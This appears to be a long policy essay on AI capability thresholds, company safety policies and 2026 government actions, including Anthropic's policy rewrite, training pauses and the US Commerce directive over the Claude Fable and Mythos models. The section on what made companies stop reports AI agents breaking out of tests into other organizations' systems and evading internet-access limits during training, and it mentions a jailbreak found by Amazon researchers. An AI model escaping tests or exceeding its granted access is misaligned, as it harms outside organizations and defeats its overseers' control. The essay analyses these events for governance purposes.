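Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, 2026, had met its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for novel ones. The first threshold covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For the second, Anthropic describes a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. To meet that threshold, the model would have to replace a specialist whom the team would otherwise need to recruit from perhaps a few hundred people in the world.

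Many levels of capability fall between those two descriptions. In June, Anthropic had judged that another model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, yet had not reached the novel-weapons threshold. The classification of Opus 5.5 also had limited practical consequences, because even reaching the novel-weapons threshold would have required only somewhat broader safeguards, not a delay.

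### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy removed its unconditional promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, having to pause while rivals continued without strong safeguards, but it expected to and wanted to change the policy beforehand.

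Karnofsky, who had written the Carnegie Endowment's primer and now worked at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the promises were binding.

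One critic replied in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had encouraged that belief. The critic wrote that in almost every conversation, employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said that outsiders should hold the company to it. The critic made an exception for Karnofsky, but another reader cited the primer to dispute this. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, later listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt Anthropic. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes Amodei's reply, which listed decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying Mythos and supporting SB 53.

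Karnofsky is right that the old policy already let Anthropic drop a commitment when rivals didn't match it, but this weakens the case for the rewrite, because the company could have waited until that happened and explained itself then. Changing the policy early was more honest than making a promise it expected to break, but it also spared the company from having to show that a particular pause would do more harm than good.

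### A threshold reached by forecast

Under its new policy, Anthropic can treat its automated-research threshold as met before the pace of progress has doubled, if it expects the doubling to happen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

After examining confidential data from Anthropic, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites METR's calculation that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

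In a wider investigation that took 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The threshold of 2 is well inside that interval, so the estimate couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold either, because the policy measures progress in the models, not staff productivity.

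Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

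Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and the determination appeared in its filings with the US securities regulator. Zinner found no separate announcement. On November 2 the company wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, had concluded that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the forecast covered models that did not yet exist.

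This trigger relied on a forecast, so it avoided the lag that made bank capital ratios so slow. But outsiders can't judge the forecast without the evidence behind it, and Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

The policy's response is mostly work for the company to do. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic checks of its models' behavior. It had already completed another planned measure on October 6, about three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the outside researchers it pays to look for them. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

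Anthropic later delayed training its next model, but did not present the delay as a consequence of reaching the threshold. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, attributes this to a recent decision to require better alignment and security for the next generation. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of the doubling time for a capability that doubles every four months.

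Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had postponed training because its safeguards were not good enough. An if-then commitment is supposed to produce this kind of delay, but Anthropic had set the standard itself, and only recently.

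### What made companies stop

The main halts of 2026 had several causes.

| Date | What stopped | For how long | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | Until it met them | Capability threshold |
| August | OpenAI's training of its latest models for release by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results | Two weeks | Incident |
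| August | Anthropic's external cyber tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training | Incidents |
| September | OpenAI's other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | Incident |
| September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Failed behavior test |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | New company standard |

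In each incident, AI models gained access they were not meant to have. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three outside organizations' systems during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. News reports differ on whether the September incident or the summer's incidents led to OpenAI's widest pause, but in both accounts OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong.

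The causes overlap in one case, OpenAI's two-week pause, which came after the July break-in but began while the company was also worried that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28.

GPT-6.1 Astra is different because, before release, it failed a test of whether it reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned task. OpenAI's three main risk categories don't directly measure this kind of behavior. A more capable model could pass the same test that a less capable one fails.

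Capability thresholds mostly changed the conditions of release, while incidents more often made companies stop. One explanation is that an incident is much harder to dispute than an evaluation result. Another is that the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks largely concern what outsiders could do with a model. The incidents began inside the companies, during tests and training, so a trigger tied to release would have come too late.

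The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because a company that prepares its safeguards in time, as Anthropic largely did before May 2025, doesn't need to halt when a model crosses the threshold. An absence of halts can therefore mean that the commitment worked or that the company judged its own safeguards generously, and the public record often doesn't show which.

### Who decides, and by when

The older regimes give outsiders more control over at least some of these decisions.

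| Regime | Who makes the determination | Time limit | Outside enforcement | Who may change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Plant's Emergency Director | 15 minutes to declare, 15 more to notify | NRC, through the license | Operator, with NRC approval for changes that weaken the plan |
| International health emergencies | WHO's Director-General | 24 hours for a government to notify WHO; none for the declaration | Very little | Member countries |
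| US banks | Supervisors, from the bank's reported capital | 45 days for a recovery plan; normally 90 to close the bank at the lowest level | Supervisors, under federal law | Regulators, within limits set by Congress |
| Chip exports | Exporter classifies the chip; BIS decides on the license | Before shipment | BIS | BIS |
| Dual-use biology | Investigator and institution; funding agency checks | Before the work starts | Loss of federal funding | Federal government |
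| AI company policies | Company executives | None for the determination | Limited | The company |

Nuclear operators and chip exporters also assess themselves, but federal officials can punish them for getting it wrong.

Without a deadline, AI companies can take much longer to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the July models did cross Anthropic's research threshold, the company took almost four months to say so. A bank in the lowest capital category would normally have closed by then. A 15-minute limit would be far too short for a question that took METR 11 weeks to study, but a company could promise to decide within a set number of weeks after an evaluator says a model may have crossed a threshold.

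Outside enforcement is beginning to appear. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. However, Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as a sign that companies may give regulators one document and use another for real decisions. Calvin complained that the legal document is weaker and has no binding rules on internal use. Anthropic says it keeps legal requirements in separate documents so that its own policy can focus on the most severe risks.

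Companies also revise their thresholds often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them between February and July 2026. At least one of those revisions changed the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Frequent changes make sense when the science is new. Giving public officials control of the thresholds would not prevent changes made for convenience, as the thrift crisis showed, but officials have to answer for their decisions to people outside the industry.

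Amodei now wants government to make some of these decisions. His proposal would let authorities stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards don't match its capabilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

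Congress had passed no such law by the end of November. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled, though Democrats would take control of both chambers in January and their leaders had called for a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Until such a law exists, the company that would bear the cost of a pause also decides whether a pause is required.

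## What governments did about AI by their own methods

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. Congress had passed no AI law for the purpose, so the department used export controls. Officials in Europe, the United States and China had already spent five years using other familiar policy tools on AI.

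| Measure | What officials watched | What followed | Safety researchers' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposal, April 2021 | Intended use of a system | Ban, checks before sale, disclosure or nothing | Small |
| NIST framework, January 2023 | Risks that each organization identifies | Voluntary risk management | Advice during drafting |
| China's generative AI rules, August 2023 | Possible influence on public opinion | Security assessment and registration before launch | None apparent |
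| China's emergency planning, 2025 | AI security incidents | Monitoring and a response in phases | Some public appeals |
| US Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyber capability | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees | A company's test results prompted it |
| US Commerce directive, June 2026 | A reported jailbreak | License requirement for foreign users | Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak |

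### Sorting AI by its use

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act was modelled on product-safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a lift must show that the product meets set requirements before selling it. The proposal would ban a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, would have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Chatbot providers would only have to ensure that users were told they were dealing with a machine, and most other software would face no new requirements.

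The same language model could therefore be high-risk in a recruitment tool and unregulated as a writing aid, and an improvement in its abilities triggered no new requirements. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list, based partly on evidence that they had already caused harm or serious concern. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organizations that study catastrophic risk, had sat on the Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, but the proposal shows little sign of concern about such risk. One of those organizations, the Future of Life Institute, later pressed lawmakers to cover general-purpose models.

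In the United States, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The January 2023 version lets each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, so it contains no thresholds. One passage still comes close to an if-then commitment. If severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, it advises developers to halt development and deployment safely until they can manage the risk. The passage appeared eight months before Anthropic's first policy, but it includes no test for catastrophic risk and names nobody to decide whether such a risk exists. Safety researchers may have influenced it, since Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues published advice for NIST on catastrophic risks in 2022.

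### China's tests and emergency plans

China's 2023 rules apply to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, a criterion Chinese internet regulators had used since 2018. Providers must register their models and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They must show, among other things, that a model upholds core socialist values and doesn't discriminate.

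Officials turned these aims into numerical tests. Technical requirements from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of those sampled. It also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a list of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a list it should answer. A national standard followed in 2025.

Zhang and colleagues see the standard's numerical thresholds as evidence that Chinese regulators are willing to set capability-based safety standards. This is a loose use of "capability-based", because the tests mostly measure how a model answers ordinary users. A model that could help design a pathogen but reliably refused would pass, whereas a capability evaluation tries to find out what the model could do if its refusals failed.

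A Chinese government-affiliated research institute came closer in November 2025, when it tested 15 code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from them, which is much like Karnofsky's test of what a novice could do with a model's help. The institute's report refers to frameworks from the EU, Britain and major AI developers, so the institute probably didn't arrive at the measure independently.

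In February 2025, a new Chinese national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as events to monitor and prevent. That September, the standards committee TC260 issued a guide for emergencies involving generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guide follows the phases that Chinese officials already use for natural disasters and epidemics: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Most of its triggers are observed-hazard triggers, such as a cyberattack or tampering with a model.

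Three months before TC260 published its first draft, an international group of AI experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called for institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. The timing alone doesn't show that the appeal influenced the committee.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding company-style commitments to the first two phases. For prevention, each developer would publish the dangerous capabilities it tests for, its thresholds and the safeguards required at each threshold. For early warning, each developer would run the tests at set intervals. Regulators would make both compulsory, which would give the emergency system the anticipatory trigger it mostly lacks.

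The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI had published a model framework of this kind in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that, if crossed, can lead to limits on further development or release. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had yet published the framework it promised.

Chinese regulators reacted quickly to a problem they could already see. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or production data.

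### A classified threshold for cyber capability

A test result led to the US order of June 2026. In April, Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic limited access to partners who could use the model to protect important software.

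Officials then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. An early draft would reportedly have made government review mandatory, and another gave the government 90 days with each model. President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft before signing a scaled-back version, according to the Hoover Institution. He signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It sets up the following process:

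1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. Developers who choose to take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners.
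4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

Like the companies' policies, the order uses an anticipatory trigger and a direct test, but its response is much weaker. It doesn't specify what safeguards a covered model needs or what happens if the testers find the model too dangerous to release. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so a developer may decline the review or release the model whatever the testers find.

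David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the change from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other release preparations. He also wrote that the process should cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and exclude routine updates, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

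The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three possible gaps. Major developers might refuse to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

Anthropic both prompted the order and contributed to it. Anthropic says it worked with the government on the approach for ten weeks up to the end of June, so the work would have started around April 21. But the president assigned the determination to an intelligence agency with its own long experience of finding and exploiting software flaws.

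### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few partners could use Mythos. By the night of Friday, June 12, nobody outside the company could use either model.

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). An official and an Anthropic source give different accounts of what followed in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Anthropic source says the company got a call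 at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. The government's letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10.

The letter required a license before any foreign national could use the models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

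People still dispute how dangerous the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that three less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

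Like a nuclear plant's emergency action levels, the directive was a response to a failed protection. But a plant's crew knows in advance which failures require action, while Commerce had set no public standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be. Anthropic says every developer's safeguards have weaknesses of this kind, and it objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

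### Whether using a model counts as an export

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately notify a single company of a new license requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce had often used such letters to stop shipments of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. No previous letter was known to cover every foreigner in the world.

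Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the legal basis for Commerce's order. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the order to foreign nationals of every country. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

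The hardest question is whether Anthropic exported anything. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS had earlier said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

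Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy a model through distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backward from them to the source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested that individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop controlled items. But the letter restricted the models themselves and named no such items.

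The January 2025 rule on model weights would have given Commerce an existing category to work from, but the administration had already promised not to enforce it. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing that cloud access to a model isn't a release. The essay calls the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

Export controls were also a poor match for the risk. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, but the license requirement didn't apply to Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. Export controls did let the government act quickly, because BIS could send the letter the same day, without new legislation or a public notice.

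### How the suspension ended

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos without a license. On June 30, he removed the license requirement for both Mythos and Fable, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable returned the next day.

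In between, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, Commerce's own AI testing center, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it suggests that the original safeguards were already good and the suspension was mostly a false alarm.

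Commerce attached conditions when it ended the controls. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look harder for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on security for future models, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Commerce reserved the right to require licenses again if circumstances changed or the company didn't keep its commitments. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and staff and computing power for testing. The president had made such access voluntary for every developer ten days before the suspension, but Anthropic now had a much stronger reason to provide it.

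Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. A scale like this could give officials the threshold they lacked in June, though the companies that wrote the scale would have a reason to set the threshold high.

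### A voluntary framework in secret

OpenAI had planned a wider launch of its GPT-5.6 model, but on June 26 it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. OpenAI said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

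The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that review had become voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a frequent critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that governments may sometimes need to restrict a model. It objects to officials doing so without public rules, court review or a mandate from Congress. OpenAI could legally have refused, but a company that had just seen a rival lose its newest products was unlikely to do so.

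Officials finished the framework required by the June order on time but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, and that the framework itself is unclassified but withheld. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out, and that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

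Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that adversaries could learn which attacks the government can and can't detect if the tests were public. Secrecy also makes the tests harder to prepare for, as it does with bank stress tests. But Hickok points out that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently.

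The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centers as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, but an extra assessor would take up part of a 30-day review.

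By November, CAISI, the government's public source of test results, had stopped publishing its research. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

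By then the administration was also pursuing a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also committed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, the kind of failure behind that summer's incidents.

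## Would regulators have reached capability triggers without safety researchers?

When the US government asked the NSA in June 2026 to decide which AI models had dangerous cyber abilities, AI safety researchers had been proposing triggers of that kind for almost three years. The order therefore can't settle whether officials would have thought of one alone. The problem is easier to handle as four questions:

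- Would regulators have set any trigger for AI?
- Would it have depended on what models can do?
- Would it have come before a serious harm?
- Would it have bound anyone?

"Without safety researchers" also needs a definition. If nobody had ever worried about catastrophic risk from AI, Anthropic would probably not exist, and the technology might have developed on another schedule. A narrower, more useful definition is that models improved as they did, but nobody in AI safety proposed capability thresholds or built tests for dangerous abilities. The claim needs a deadline too, because regulators would presumably adopt capability triggers eventually, after enough disasters. The deadline used here is the end of 2026, a little over three years after Anthropic's first policy.

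### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a regulator who set a capability trigger for AI without knowing about the researchers' proposals. Precedents from other fields are weaker evidence because they show what regulators are willing to do, but not that they would have done it for AI in time. Documents can sometimes show who took an idea from whom, and countries whose officials had less contact with the researchers offer a rough comparison. China offers the closest comparison, but its official tests mostly don't measure dangerous abilities, and the institute that did test for them knew about the foreign frameworks.

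The Carnegie Endowment's primer says there was little discussion of such ideas before late 2023, but that is weak evidence that regulators wouldn't have reached them on their own within four years. Few officials had a reason to think about dangerous abilities in language models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and nobody needed to invent the idea again after Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. Regulators therefore had only about ten months to come up with it first.

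### Why regulators might have got there alone

Reviewers of dual-use biology already ask what an experiment is likely to produce, and bank supervisors use hypothetical recessions to set requirements for banks. An official who knew both systems would have known most of the parts of an if-then commitment.

Weapons experts had also begun to ask what AI could do. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on this risk by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked on drug-discovery software. A Swiss government laboratory that deals with nuclear, biological and chemical threats had invited their company to discuss how new technology might be misused. Their model normally penalized toxic molecules, but they changed it to reward toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. This was in effect a capability evaluation prompted by arms-control concerns. No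 regulator is known to have set a threshold in response, but a chemical-weapons inspector would have understood the danger without an AI safety researcher's help.

Policy researchers were also studying other industries. *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes workshops held in the fall of 2022 to draw lessons for AI from how several industries had developed standards. The workshops took place almost a year before Anthropic's policy, but they were not clearly independent of safety researchers, because CSET had started in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky then led.

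Cybersecurity was probably the easiest route to capability triggers. The NSA needed no new theory to care about a model that finds software flaws quickly, and financial officials needed none to worry that a model could break into banks. The June order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes as a sign of concern for the financial sector. CSIS adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been talking for months with AI developers about possible threats.

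### Why they might have stopped short

Most binding trigger regimes followed a disaster or a scare, and the early rules for AI depended on uses or computing power. Regulators who looked to other safety-critical industries might also have adopted risk thresholds rather than capability triggers. Koessler and colleagues list regulators of nuclear power, shipping, aviation and spaceflight that require or recommend such thresholds. Some regulators instead require companies to use the best available technology. A similar rule for AI would require every developer to use the best available safeguards whatever its model could do, so it would need no capability test.

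AI policy adopted the language of risk early. NIST's 2023 framework left each organization to set its own risk tolerance, and under the EU's AI Act, measures for the largest models should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. A regulator that tried to turn this language into a numerical limit would have run into the same difficulty that led Koessler and colleagues to recommend capability thresholds, and might have adopted the same kind of trigger some years later.

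*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an experiment. It draws lessons for AI from nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and proposes a system of safety documentation and accountability. It borrows from aviation the idea of records that let an outside authority trace software through its whole life. It also cites the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident, and suggests that a similar cap could reward AI companies for adopting strict standards. These lessons are sensible, but capability thresholds aren't among the main ones. The comparison is imperfect, because such thresholds were already familiar by 2025 and the team may have chosen a subject that fewer people had covered.

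The EU Act contains a binding test of capability, but the criteria that Kierans and colleagues quote from its Annex XIII combine benchmark results and autonomy with parameter count, training data size and market reach. The Act presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. So capability entered European law alongside measures that regulators already favoured. It is hard to give regulators sole credit even for this, given the Future of Life Institute's lobbying.

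### What the companies borrowed

The clearest documented example of borrowing is Anthropic's use of biosafety levels (BSL), from which it mainly took the idea of precautions that get stricter at each level. A microbe doesn't normally become more capable while a laboratory works with it, so Anthropic had to add repeated tests for AI systems, whose abilities keep changing. It acknowledged this difference by contrasting the "relatively stable BSL system" with the "rapid iteration and course correction" it expected to need.

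OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used scales from other fields, OpenAI to describe a danger and Google DeepMind to describe a precaution, but their triggers came from elsewhere. OpenAI's 2023 framework illustrated its Critical level for weapons with a new threat comparable to a Class A biological agent, a category from CDC's ranking of possible bioterrorism agents. Google DeepMind's first framework based its security levels on work by RAND, a research institute, about how well a company must protect model weights against different kinds of attackers.

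The idea of capability triggers came partly from machine learning. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Toby Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that AI researchers already relied heavily on model evaluation and, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, proposed "extending this toolbox" to extreme risks. People who built AI models routinely tested the models' abilities, while regulators more often had to work from a product's specification or accident record. Regulators could still have hired people with experience of such testing.

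To find precedents, Karnofsky used money from Open Philanthropy to commission studies of standards in other industries, offering at least $75 an hour. He wanted to know who had written each standard, how auditors avoided being fooled, and whether the standard had anticipated the risk or responded to it. He was particularly interested in voluntary standards that had later shaped regulation. The studies covered the Basel bank rules, nuclear safety, the select agent program, bank stress tests and many other subjects. One examined the precautions NASA took in case the Apollo 11 astronauts brought back life from the moon, a clear example of a safeguard that anticipated a risk.

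In *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards*, Karnofsky called the several dozen studies informative and helpful but had not yet written up his conclusions, so it is hard to trace any part of an if-then commitment to a particular industry. When he asked for the studies, he already had in mind a standard under which a developer would test for a dangerous ability and, if it found one, hold the model back until named safety measures were in place. He wanted help making such a standard work and getting companies to adopt it. The basic idea therefore did not come from the studies, though they may have improved the commitments a good deal.

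### Conditional rules by another argument

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and a group of mostly academic co-authors proposed conditional rules for AI, starting from the goal of basing policy on scientific evidence rather than from the danger of catastrophe. They suggested a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible policy responses. The conditions could be specific model capabilities or demonstrated harms. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, wrote that the blueprint bore a "striking resemblance" to if-then commitments.

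Karnofsky's argument began with a danger too great to learn about from experience and asked which AI ability would create it. Bommasani and his co-authors began with a dispute about evidence. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree beforehand on what evidence would justify which response. An official who thought the fear of AI-assisted weapons was exaggerated could accept this, and so could an ordinary regulator who disliked acting on guesses.

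The proposal is nonetheless poor evidence of independent invention. By 2024, several leading companies had published their policies and 16 had signed the Seoul commitments. Californians were also debating SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write such commitments and keep them. Scholars of AI policy almost certainly knew about all this. They were also not regulators, who would have had to choose and defend the conditions.

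Their blueprint could also lead to quite different rules, because it accepts demonstrated harms as conditions. A government could follow it faithfully and write only observed-hazard triggers. Transformer complains that some people used the phrase "evidence-based" to put off any rule about risks that had not yet appeared, and argues that anyone serious about evidence should name the findings that would make them act. The complaint is fair, and safety researchers had by then added this kind of detail by naming particular abilities and starting to build tests for them.

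### How independent the 2026 order was

The June 2026 order is the best candidate for a capability trigger that officials created from their own tradition. The text gives this view some support, since NIST appears only as one of the bodies consulted and the White House mentions neither CAISI nor any company's evaluations.

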